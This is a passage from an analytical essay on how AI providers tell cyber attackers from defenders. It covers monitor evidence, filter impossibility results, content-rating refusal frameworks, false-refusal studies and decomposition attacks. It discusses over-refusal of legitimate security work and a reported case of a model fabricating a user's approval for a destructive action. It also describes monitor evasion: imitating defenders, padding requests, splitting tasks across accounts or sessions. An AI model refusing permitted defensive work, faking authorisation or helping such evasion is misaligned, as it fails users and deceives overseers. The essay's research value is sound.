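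Chakraborty and colleagues show how evidence accumulates across samples, using the example of a social media account that may be a bot. One post may reveal little, but the total variation distance between two sources' collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the sources write identically. For the 55% and 45% clue, the distance grows from 0.1 for one request to about 0.68 for 100. The number of samples a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the single-sample distance, so if attackers halve the difference between their requests and defenders', a monitor needs about four times as many requests to reach the same accuracy.

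Evidence from a user's history also arrives late. By the time the suspicion reaches 79%, the attacker may already have 44 answers, and one working trigger might have been enough. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to ignoring alarms or acting on every one, which is expensive when few users are hackers. For a company that sells access to a model, waiting makes sense only if the answers it gives in the meantime do limited harm. The company also has to choose how much of a user's activity to judge at once, which Axelsson called the unit of analysis problem.

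### Independence and imitation

Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that if the company already knew whether the user was an attacker or a defender, one request would not help it predict the next. Real requests often break this assumption. A maintainer whose test keeps failing may send 30 versions of the same question, which together carry little more evidence than one. If 30 requests amount to six independent pieces of evidence, they multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 237, and the suspicion is 0.3% instead of 19%. A monitor that ignored the repetition could block the maintainer for asking the same question many times.

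Dependence between requests can also help a monitor. Requests for functions that encrypt files, list every file on a computer, or display a payment notice are each ordinary. The combination is less ordinary, so a monitor that reads all three requests together may find evidence that none of them contains separately. But if defenders and attackers are equally likely to make each request, given all the requests before it, then each likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however long the history is.

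Attackers can try to bring the ratios closer to 1. An attacker who knows that requests for exploits look suspicious can avoid them and send only what a maintainer would send, which reduces the distance between P and Q. An attacker can also add harmless requests, each of which lowers the odds. Five messages, each half as common among attackers as among defenders, would cut the 19% in the example to about 0.7%. An attacker can also divide the work among accounts. If 45 suspicious requests are split evenly among nine accounts that the company can't connect, each account has only five, and the probability that it belongs to an attacker is about 0.25%.

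Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume that a provider can trace requests to one user, and find that mixing in harmless requests makes their monitors less accurate. They also say that detecting misuse from individual prompts is impossible. The total variation bound supports that claim only when attackers' and defenders' prompts have the same distribution. The more the distributions differ, the stronger the evidence one prompt can provide.

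However, an attacker who imitates defenders and never asks for an exploit doesn't get one from the model, at least not directly. The refusal rule therefore withholds a kind of help even though it fails to separate attackers from defenders. How much that matters depends on whether the attacker can get the exploit elsewhere or assemble it from harmless-looking answers.

### What verified identity changes

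Verifying users' identities can lower the odds that a request comes from an attacker, even before the company reads it. Suppose attackers send one in 1,000 requests from ordinary users, but only one in 100,000 from users whose identity and employer the company has checked. A user in each group then sends the same message, which an attacker is 18 times as likely to send as a legitimate user. The chance that the sender is an attacker is now just under 2% for the ordinary user and about 0.02% for the verified one. A company could reasonably refuse the first user and help the second, even though their requests are identical.

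One could also treat the identity check as another piece of evidence, and the arithmetic would be the same. It differs from a claim in the prompt because it is harder to fake. The claim "I maintain this program" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if attackers type it as often as maintainers do. A check against an official record can shift the odds far more, provided that attackers rarely pass it and rarely steal the accounts of people who have passed it.

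The example assumes that verified defenders send the same mix of requests as other defenders. Penetration testers probably don't, since writing exploits is part of their job, so a request for an exploit is weaker evidence against a verified tester than against an average user. If a company lowered the starting odds for verified testers but kept the old likelihood ratios, it would still refuse them too often.

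### Limits on keeping dangerous content in

Several formal results concern the different task of stopping a model from giving out forbidden content, no matter who asks. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined filters that judge the meaning of a text. They began with Rice's theorem (1953), under which no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls into a forbidden class. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a piece of code is malicious. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they argue that the difficulty of detecting viruses shows that the problem remains hard in practice.

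Their second result applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user requests, that the user can undo the disguise, and that the filter checks only the answer, with no information about which disguise the user requested. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter must allow every answer or none. The proof doesn't cover filters that also check the user's message, and the 2023 models often made mistakes when following such instructions.

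Both results are about blocking content, not telling users apart. A filter that overcame both limits could determine exactly what a picture would do to the photo viewer, but not whether the maintainer or the intruder had asked for the picture.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter that sees one conversation at a time can rarely stop a decomposition attack. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so the argument is strongest for attackers who already have some skill. The argument is also a reason to keep a history of conversations, and they recommend borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security.

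In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues turn this argument into a measure of how much a set of answers raises an adversary's confidence in a forbidden conclusion, even if every answer looks safe. If confidence rises from p to p′, the leakage is p′ × log(p′/p). Using natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% leaks about 1.98 units. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but leaks only about 0.02 units, because the adversary still doesn't know the answer.

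If a safeguard limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, the total limit for k answers is k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between them. A company worried about 50 related questions would therefore have to set a much lower limit for each answer than a company worried about a single question.

The paper also proves that such limits reduce what honest users can learn. One of its safeguards randomly replaces some answers with blanks. If the most revealing answer would leak ten times the permitted amount, the safeguard returns one answer in ten, and honest users get a tenth of the value. A more general theorem shows that, under any safeguard that meets the limit, honest users can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what the adversary wants to know, or if the answers steer the adversary towards a harmless conclusion. The photo viewer's maintainer and the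 intruder both want to know whether an input triggers the flaw, so the theorem implies that a safeguard can do little to help one without helping the other.

To apply these bounds, a company would need to list the forbidden conclusions and estimate what adversaries already know, which is difficult in security, where new flaws appear every day. The theorems also assume a safeguard that treats everyone alike. They show what is lost by blocking information if the company can't tell users apart, but they don't prove that it can't.

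Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, attackers can write harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to create but take a fixed amount of time to solve. This limit is separate from the one set by total variation distance, because the harmful prompts do differ from the innocent ones and the model has enough time to find the difference, but the filter doesn't.

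The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any company sells one. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, though they note that attacks in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them. They also prove results for more powerful prompt filters, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker. Finally, they show that a filter that checks answers can be unable to tell some harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result uses a definition of "harmful" made for the proof, so it doesn't show that a filter would miss a typical exploit.

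Ball and colleagues conclude that no company can guarantee safety with external filters alone, and that the model has to exercise judgment. If they are right, this favours trained refusals over lightweight classifiers as a defence against disguised requests. It doesn't affect the message about captions, because that request isn't disguised.

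## Rules that rate the content of a request instead of its purpose

A company can't tell who sent the message about captions, but it can estimate what a good answer would let anyone do. It can weigh how far a picture that crashes a program would advance an attack, how much harm the attack could cause, and how much the picture would help people who maintain software. None of this requires guessing who the sender is, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing an innocent purpose. The best case for request-level rules is that they can separate kinds of help even if they can't separate users.

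*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for rating requests by their content instead of their purpose. The team came from Irregular and the University of Zurich, and AISI provided part of its funding.

### Five ratings

The framework rates each request on five scales, on the assumption that the model does everything the user asks.

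| Rating | What it estimates | Lowest and highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the answer would do | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer shows, whatever the user's own skill | Non-expert; expert with ten or more years' experience |
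| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never; routinely |

An attacker's gain from an answer is the increase in the attack's chance of success, multiplied by the harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together give a rough idea of that increase, which is largest when the answer supplies much of the work the attack needs, at a skill level the attacker couldn't reach alone. The defenders' gain depends on how much each answer helps and how many defenders ask for it. Complexity also affects the defenders' gain, because an expert answer is most useful to a defender with no expert to consult.

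The frequency rating roughly corresponds to P in the earlier formula, the share of defenders' requests that a message makes up. The framework doesn't estimate Q, the same share for attackers, and without it a company can't work out how likely a sender is to be an attacker. Linder and colleagues list an estimate of Q as a possible addition and suspect that the ratio of the two shares may matter more than the defenders' share alone.

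To develop the scales, security experts wrote requests they expected to be harmless, dual-use or malicious. They rated each request on draft scales, ignoring any stated purpose, and then looked for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Such a pair showed that the scales were missing something, so the experts revised them and tried again until they found no more obvious cases. This is a good way to find missing considerations, but it doesn't show that people outside the group would give the same ratings.

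The scales can separate requests that older ways of classifying attacks group together. For example, two requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Cisco Meraki network device and the other on a Windows computer. Attackers do this to keep their access after a restart, and Windows administrators do it for ordinary reasons. MITRE ATT&CK, the Cyber Kill Chain and Mandiant's attack life cycle, which sort actions by technique or by stage of an attack, each put both requests in the same class. Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, and the Windows request as low risk, apprentice-level and quite common.

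They rate the defensive benefit of both requests as negligible, although they also describe the Windows request as relevant to defence. Their strictest example policy requires at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both the Windows administrator and the Cisco attacker.

### When only the preamble changes

Linder and colleagues also gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, downloading them, and deleting the day's activity logs. All three models refused the version with an openly malicious preamble and complied with the other. The experts rated the request as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with moderate risk, limited defensive benefit and few legitimate users. By those ratings, the models' compliance is more worrying than their refusal. But the demonstration used only one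 pair of requests, and the paper doesn't name the models.

Yuan and colleagues give a similar example about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one wording in full but refused another that asked for the same figures. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge whether the answer would make harm materially easier. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points. The two models differ in many other ways, but there was also an improvement on these prompts in a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training. The tests covered many kinds of harm, so they don't show how large the gain was for hacking.

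However, OpenAI's policy still gives some weight to intent. If a user openly says they plan to do harm, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give. This exception makes sense because defenders rarely announce a malicious purpose, which makes an announcement much stronger evidence than an innocent claim. A rule that ignores all stated purposes loses this evidence, but the loss is probably small, since an attacker who is refused can delete the incriminating sentence and try again.

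Later models vary in how much a preamble affects them. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by putting four innocent explanations, such as a university assignment or a penetration test for a client, in front of requests from 50 security tasks. Three of the models hardly changed their responses. The university assignment reduced the share of risky requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused from 54.5% to 20.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without an explanation, but the university assignment reduced the share of safe requests it helped with from 53.4% to 37.0%.

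### Four requests about one codebase

Linder and colleagues illustrate the contribution scale with four requests about the same private codebase.

| Request | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Check the code for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none |
| Look for common vulnerabilities | Minimal |
| Look for vulnerabilities and write an exploit for any that turn up | Meaningful |
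| Do all of that, then find machines to attack and run the exploit against them | Full or nearly full |

Even here, an intruder with a stolen copy of the code could claim that it is private as easily as its owner could.

The paper rates these requests only for contribution, so which of them a policy would refuse depends on the other four ratings. It gives three example policies but doesn't recommend any of them. The strict policy allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit. It would probably allow the search for vulnerabilities, if the rater thought the risk low, and refuse the request to write an exploit. Read literally, it would also refuse the syntax check, which has almost no defensive benefit, though a company would presumably apply the policy only to security requests. All three policies refuse the paper's example of a high-risk request with negligible benefit,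 so none of them is likely to allow attacks on strangers' machines.

The policies differ most over the exploit. The paper lists their decisions for several combinations of ratings, and the four below all have a meaningful contribution and medium risk. "Middle" is the less permissive of the two policies that use all five ratings.

| Complexity | Defensive benefit | Frequency | Permissive | Middle | Strict |
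|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Significant | Quite common | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Expert | Moderate | Quite common | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Help | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the middle policy, a drop from "significant" to "moderate" benefit, or from "quite common" to "quite uncommon", is enough to change the response from help to refusal. The framework defines "moderate" benefit as protection against one specific vulnerability or a small class of related attacks, which is what a single fix provides. The policy would therefore tend to refuse a maintainer who needs an exploit to check a fix, even if every rater applied the scales correctly. OpenAI describes a similar problem with its own models, where authorised testers may be refused when they have to go beyond analysis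 and confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

The photo viewer's maintainer needs less than an exploit, but the four requests go straight from looking for flaws to exploiting them, with no request for a proof of concept in between. A rater might reasonably call a picture that crashes the viewer a minimal contribution with low risk and moderate benefit. In one case in the paper with that combination of ratings, the middle policy helps and the strict policy refuses, although the refusal contradicts the paper's own description of the strict policy. Triggering a flaw like Lunary's is the same act as exploiting it, so the maintainer's request would count as a request for an exploit from the start.

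The permissive policy would help most maintainers, but it also allows one of the paper's more alarming requests. The user wants to change a network monitor so that it raises no alerts about data sent to certain addresses outside business hours. The experts rated this as a minimal contribution with moderate defensive benefit, although it would be a natural step before stealing data.

### Whether raters agree

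Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about contribution, but they give no agreement statistic for any of the scales and no error rate for any of the policies. Their experts disagreed about whether extracting data from NTDS.dit, the file that holds a Windows network's scrambled account passwords, takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues call the frequency rating highly subjective and recommend basing it on usage data instead. Some examples in the appendix also use levels that don't appear in the published scales, such as "primary execution". The framework has no automatic rater, which a company would need to apply the scales to millions of requests. Irregular's summary uses only low, moderate and high for every scale, which should make agreement easier but would blur some of the distinctions in the table above.

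Saebo and colleagues tested a scale similar to the contribution scale, though they didn't test the five ratings themselves. For each of 430 flaws, three security experts rated how much work would remain to turn a proof of concept into an attack. At level 1, the proof of concept shows only that someone can trigger the flaw. At level 2, it gives an attacker limited control. At level 3, it gives them a powerful and reusable capability, and at level 4, it is close to a finished attack.

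Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.615. If a company allowed levels 1 and 2 and refused levels 3 and 4, two experts would make opposite decisions in roughly one case in six. That is tolerable for research, but it would frustrate a maintainer whose request was allowed or refused depending on which expert's judgements were used to train the filter.

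Still, the ratings do partly reflect how much a proof of concept helps in writing an exploit. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, having one raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. The benefit of having a proof of concept jumped between levels 2 and 3, which supports putting the border there. The experts placed 273 of the 430 proofs of concept above that border, so a rule that allowed only those below it would still refuse nearly two thirds of them.

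The safeguards on commercial models don't yet make this distinction. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 in the lower two levels. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous ones and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. Almost all refusals by closed models were provider blocks. Saebo and colleagues score each model by the gap between its refusal rates for risky and safe requests. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. A model that explained every flaw and refused every proof of concept and exploit would have scored 0.733 without rating any of them.

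The companies' caution may explain this more than any difficulty with rating content. OpenAI says it started conservatively with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's filters block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this gets in the way of harmless users.

Models can already rate content well when the distinction is simple. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 3,133 requests into requests for executable code and requests for security knowledge. Their agreement was 0.876 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect, and all five chose the same label for 69.3% of the requests. But models can agree and still be wrong, and the requests came from collections built to test harmful use, not from defenders at work.

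Dual-use cases seem to be much harder for automatic raters. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm ratings of a model's answers with the average ratings of four people, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average error was 0.17 for harmless requests, 0.21 for malicious ones and 0.78 for dual-use ones, where Claude mostly rated the harm too low. The people also disagreed most about the dual-use cases.

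Uppaal and colleagues then used Claude to grade 20 models' answers to five wordings of each dual-use request, across several kinds of harm including hacking. For about a quarter of the requests, a model gave safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others. Some of these differences may be grading errors. Claude also judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, so leaving out detail did not reliably make an answer safe. When the model first turned the request into a safer task, Claude judged 19% of the answers unsafe.

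### Information the ratings leave out

Linder and colleagues call rating individual requests "necessary but not sufficient" because it can miss decomposition attacks like the one they see in an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. The scales also rate writing a script the same as running it, which is a serious gap for agents. The paper suggests adding a separate rating to distinguish the two.

Researchers disagree about what a rule should consider besides content. The experts consulted for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) observed that requests with no clearly stated intent are easier to read as dual-use. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Borges, Price and Levinson want safeguards to reason about intent and authorisation. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Jones, Dziemian and colleagues argue that agents can't reliably verify authorisation and should inspect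 the target before deciding. Linder and colleagues suggest keeping the five ratings but applying looser limits to users whose identity the company has checked.

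## What defenders' real requests show about false refusals

The experts who helped Linder and colleagues had to imagine what defenders ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, instead uses 2,390 requests collected from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this US contest, student teams protect live systems while professional attackers try to break in. Because the students were there to defend, Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a false refusal. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) had measured a false refusal rate for cybersecurity requests, but Campbell and colleagues point out that it used synthetic challenges.

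### The students' requests

The researchers sent each request with no earlier conversation. The three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers searched the answers for refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I can't", and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the answers. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

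| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With offensive vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without offensive vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Offensive vocabulary" means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "dump". System hardening, which means locking down a computer's settings, has the highest refusal rate even though it is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

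This may be partly because of how the study detected refusals. It counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "potentially dangerous". A helpful answer about malware could easily call a file potentially malicious, and good advice on hardening might warn about a potentially dangerous setting, so the study would have recorded both as refusals.

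Three of the researchers checked the phrase search by reading 200 answers. The search marked 100 of these as refusals, the readers marked 70, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. The search therefore raised 35 false alarms among the 100 answers it marked and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the search marked half of this sample and only 12.2% of the full data. If the same error rates held throughout, the full data would contain about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, which almost cancel out. The overall figure of 12% may therefore be about right, while the figures for particular tasks could be quite wrong.

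Some of the other results rest on few requests. The published percentages imply that only 118 of the 2,390 requests contained offensive vocabulary, and that the models refused 36 of those. The highest refusal rate in the paper is 50%, for requests that contained both offensive vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, and it appears to come from ten requests.

The requests with and without offensive vocabulary aren't matched pairs, although the paper describes them as semantically equivalent. The 11.2% covers every request that lacked the eleven words, including routine questions about logs. A student working out what a piece of malware does is more likely to write "payload" than one reading a log, and is also asking for something more sensitive, so the task could explain both the word and the refusal.

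It is also unclear how much the refusals hindered the students. The researchers describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

### Predicting refusals

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a request whether the model would refuse it. One classifier used text embeddings, which represent similar texts with similar lists of numbers. Another used only the offensive vocabulary and the terms that suggested authorisation.

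The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier using embeddings scored 0.827, the one using vocabulary and authorisation terms scored 0.572, and the one using only which model had received the request scored 0.623.

These figures measure how predictable refusals are. They can't measure how well refusals separate attackers from defenders, because the data contain no attackers' requests. A model that refused every message about ransomware and answered everything else would have perfectly predictable refusals, with an AUC of 1, even though it would treat criminals and hospital administrators alike.

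The researchers infer that the models respond to a general resemblance to harmful content rather than to particular words. The word list's low score only weakly supports this, because words that appear in 5% of requests can't help a classifier rank the other 95%. Even a near-tripling of refusals therefore gives an AUC of only about 0.54. Embeddings cover every request, and they reflect vocabulary as well as meaning.

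Refused requests tended to resemble one another. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to each refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to each answered request. But they had still answered about two thirds of the requests most similar to a refused one, so a student who was refused could often have found a very similar request that worked.

Refusals by newer models can be even easier to predict. *CT0* (2026) describes a model built for security work that refused 81% of aggressive prompts and 13% of benign ones. A classifier that saw only the prompt predicted these refusals with an AUC of 0.932. The researchers presumably sorted the prompts by what they asked for. If so, the 68-point gap shows that the model separates kinds of help, not that it separates attackers from defenders.

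### How the rates have moved

The three models in the student study date from 2024, so its rates are out of date. By 2026, Anthropic's models, at least, rarely refused ordinary security work when they ran without an outer filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with 61 prompts that the model should help with, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and 61 that it should refuse, such as writing malware. The company ran each prompt ten times. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives results from an earlier version of the test.

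| Model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests | Gap in refusal rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 92.8% | 96.7% | 89.5 |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | 96.9% | 90.7% | 87.6 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 99.0% | 90.7% | 89.7 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 99.7% | 83.6% | 83.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 98.4% | 90.3% | 88.7 |

The last column treats every failure to help as a refusal. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, false refusals fell from about 7% to under 2%, but refusals of malicious requests fell too, and the gap between the two rates hardly changed. On these numbers, the models got no better at telling the two sets of requests apart. Anthropic revised the test during this period, so differences of a point or two mean little.

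The trend wasn't steady either. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the permitted ones.

A low false refusal rate means little if a model refuses almost nothing, and six of the eight models that Jones and colleagues tested had near-zero refusal rates on offensive tasks. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues similarly that, in biology, the refusal rate alone ranks models incorrectly. It adds Youden's J, which is also a difference between two rates.

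Filters around the models block much more defensive work than the models themselves refuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average when the model launched in June 2026. That figure covers all topics and includes correct interventions, so it isn't a false refusal rate.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran a test closer to the student study. It sampled real cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, though still more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that in a separate test the filter caught essentially all the harmful examples, so there is no sign that it lets through more plainly harmful requests than before.

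The next version brought a larger drop. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If attackers are as rare as in the earlier example, where they received under 2% of refusals, nearly all of the blocks removed must have affected people who meant no harm.

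However, Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it designed the classifier to let that use through. Fable's filter is designed to block penetration testing, so when it stops an honest tester, Anthropic doesn't count that false refusal as a false positive. The published figures may therefore improve without helping the defenders whose work looks most like an attack. Most of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested still refused every proof of concept. Bianco (August 2026) was still warning in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to attacks in progress.

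The 12.2% from 2024 and the 1.6% for Mythos 5.1 come from different requests and different ways of counting, so they don't measure a single trend. But they are consistent with a change in where refusals happen. The models wrote the refusals the students got, whereas a refusal a defender gets in 2026 is more likely to come from the filter.

### Whether saying "I'm authorised" should help

The students who mentioned their authorisation got refusals nearly twice as often as those who didn't. The study defined such mentions broadly, counting "authorized" and "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side) but also "our network", "pentest" and "defender". "Pentest", short for penetration test, might raise suspicion by itself, and a search for "defender" may also have picked up questions about Microsoft's antivirus program.

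A second experiment gives better evidence because it kept the tasks the same. Campbell and colleagues used a model to remove terms that suggested authorisation from requests while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, not far above the 11.6% for students who had never mentioned authorisation. But the researchers seem to have reworded only requests that had already been refused. Models often respond differently to a second attempt, so some of these requests might have succeeded without any change. The paper describes no control group in which the researchers sent the original wording again. Also, the one reworded request printed in the paper still mentions a training purpose.

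The researchers suggest that the statements might backfire because they signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or because the model has learned from its training that people who claim to be authorised are often trying to trick it.

The second reason would make sense if attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do. Only about one in twenty of the students' requests contained any of the terms. Suppose attackers send one request in 1,000 and claim authorisation in one in ten of theirs. A claim would then raise the probability that the sender is an attacker from 0.1% to 0.2%. If attackers made the claim in only one in forty, the probability would fall to 0.05%. The study can't show which is closer because it has no requests from attackers. Either change is too small to affect a sensible decision about most requests.

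Attackers can also adapt. If models complied more often with requests that included the claim, every attacker would include it, since typing it takes almost no effort, and it would stop being evidence of good faith. If models refused such requests more often, attackers would leave the claim out, and the extra refusals would fall mainly on honest people who had tried to explain themselves. To be hard to manipulate, a model should therefore give the unsupported claim almost no weight in either direction. The 2024 models were probably right to discount the students' statements, but wrong if they refused more often because of them.

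The tests by Saebo and colleagues showed that later models still differ on this. Anthropic regards too much trust as the fault to avoid. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 says that the model accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and lists this next to the model's greater willingness to cooperate with misuse.

Claims of authorization can also come from software. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user granting it. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored.

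Campbell and colleagues worry instead about companies that set up AI agents to respond to break-ins. Such a company will probably state in its instructions that the agent has permission to analyse threats. If that statement makes the underlying model more likely to refuse, the agent may not be able to rephrase the request as a student could, and it might even report the unfinished job as done. The researchers want developers to train models on past false refusals and let models consider more of the conversation. They also want authorisation that someone can audit, which would require a check outside the text, such as verified identity.

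## Experiments on tasks spread over several requests

Campbell and colleagues wanted models to consider more of the conversation so that defenders would get fewer false refusals. Companies also have reason to look beyond the latest request because no single request in a decomposition attack looks harmful. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker could use a weak model without safeguards to pass harmless-looking parts of a task to a stronger, safer model. Brown and colleagues later pointed out that strong models would have answered that study's example tasks even without splitting them up, so newer experiments use tasks that models refuse when given the whole task.

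### Parts sent in separate conversations

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated workplace with databases, shared files and a chat system. They gave each task to seven models, once whole and once divided into an average of six parts. They cleared the conversation before each part, so the agent could learn about its earlier work only from the changes it had left in the workplace.

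| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by six of the models | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Completed by the same six | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The table counts a divided task as refused if the agent declined any of its parts, so the agents refused individual parts even less often than the table's figures for whole tasks. If all six parts of a task had the same chance of refusal, the six models would have refused about 1% to 3% of the parts. When an agent failed to complete a divided task, it had usually tried and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the model.

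Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the parts, one at a time, to three filter models that companies use to screen traffic. The filters labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Human reviewers checked a sample of 150 parts and agreed with each filter on at least 94% of them. A more careful filter would therefore have flagged few additional parts, since the reviewers also saw each part alone and found most of them harmless.

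It is less clear how much the attacker needed the strong models. A small open-weight model without safeguards refused none of the whole tasks but completed none, and the researchers didn't try it on the parts. Dividing a task makes it easier as well as less suspicious, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

DecompBench also mostly covers crimes other than breaking into software. Tampering with audit records makes up 24.5% of the tasks and financial crime another 22.1%. Data theft is one of six smaller categories. No category is specifically for finding or exploiting software flaws, although unauthorised access and code tampering come close. The parts of an exploit may look more suspicious on their own than the steps of a fraud, which can be as ordinary as reading a table of invoices. OpenAI's default filters stopped most of Wang and colleagues' exploit-writing tasks at the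 outset, so refusal rates for divided exploit development could be much higher than DecompBench's.

Nor does DecompBench contain any harmless tasks, so it can't show how many false refusals a more cautious model would cause.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, kept the parts of a task the same and changed only how those parts reached the model. They gave nine models two tasks, one about a phishing kit (a fake login page and the email that leads people to it) and one about an improvised incendiary weapon. An attempt counted as a success if the model supplied at least half of the components on a checklist.

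| How the parts arrived | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One after another in one conversation | 26% |
| In separate sessions | 37.4% |

Each figure is an average over 360 attempts. The share of failures caused by refusals also fell from one row to the next, which suggests that the models became less cautious rather than more capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were each about equally hard to misuse in all three settings. The experiments covered only two tasks, so it is hard to say whether those models are more resistant in general.

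### Parts sent in one conversation

An experiment by Yang and colleagues seems to contradict these results. Their test, 3R-Bench, contains 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three security experts sorted them into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. For half of the questions, the researchers wrote conversations that went through the task part by part and then asked for another version of the result. Eight models gave full help 74.2% of the time when they got the questions directly, but only 57.2% of the time after the conversations.

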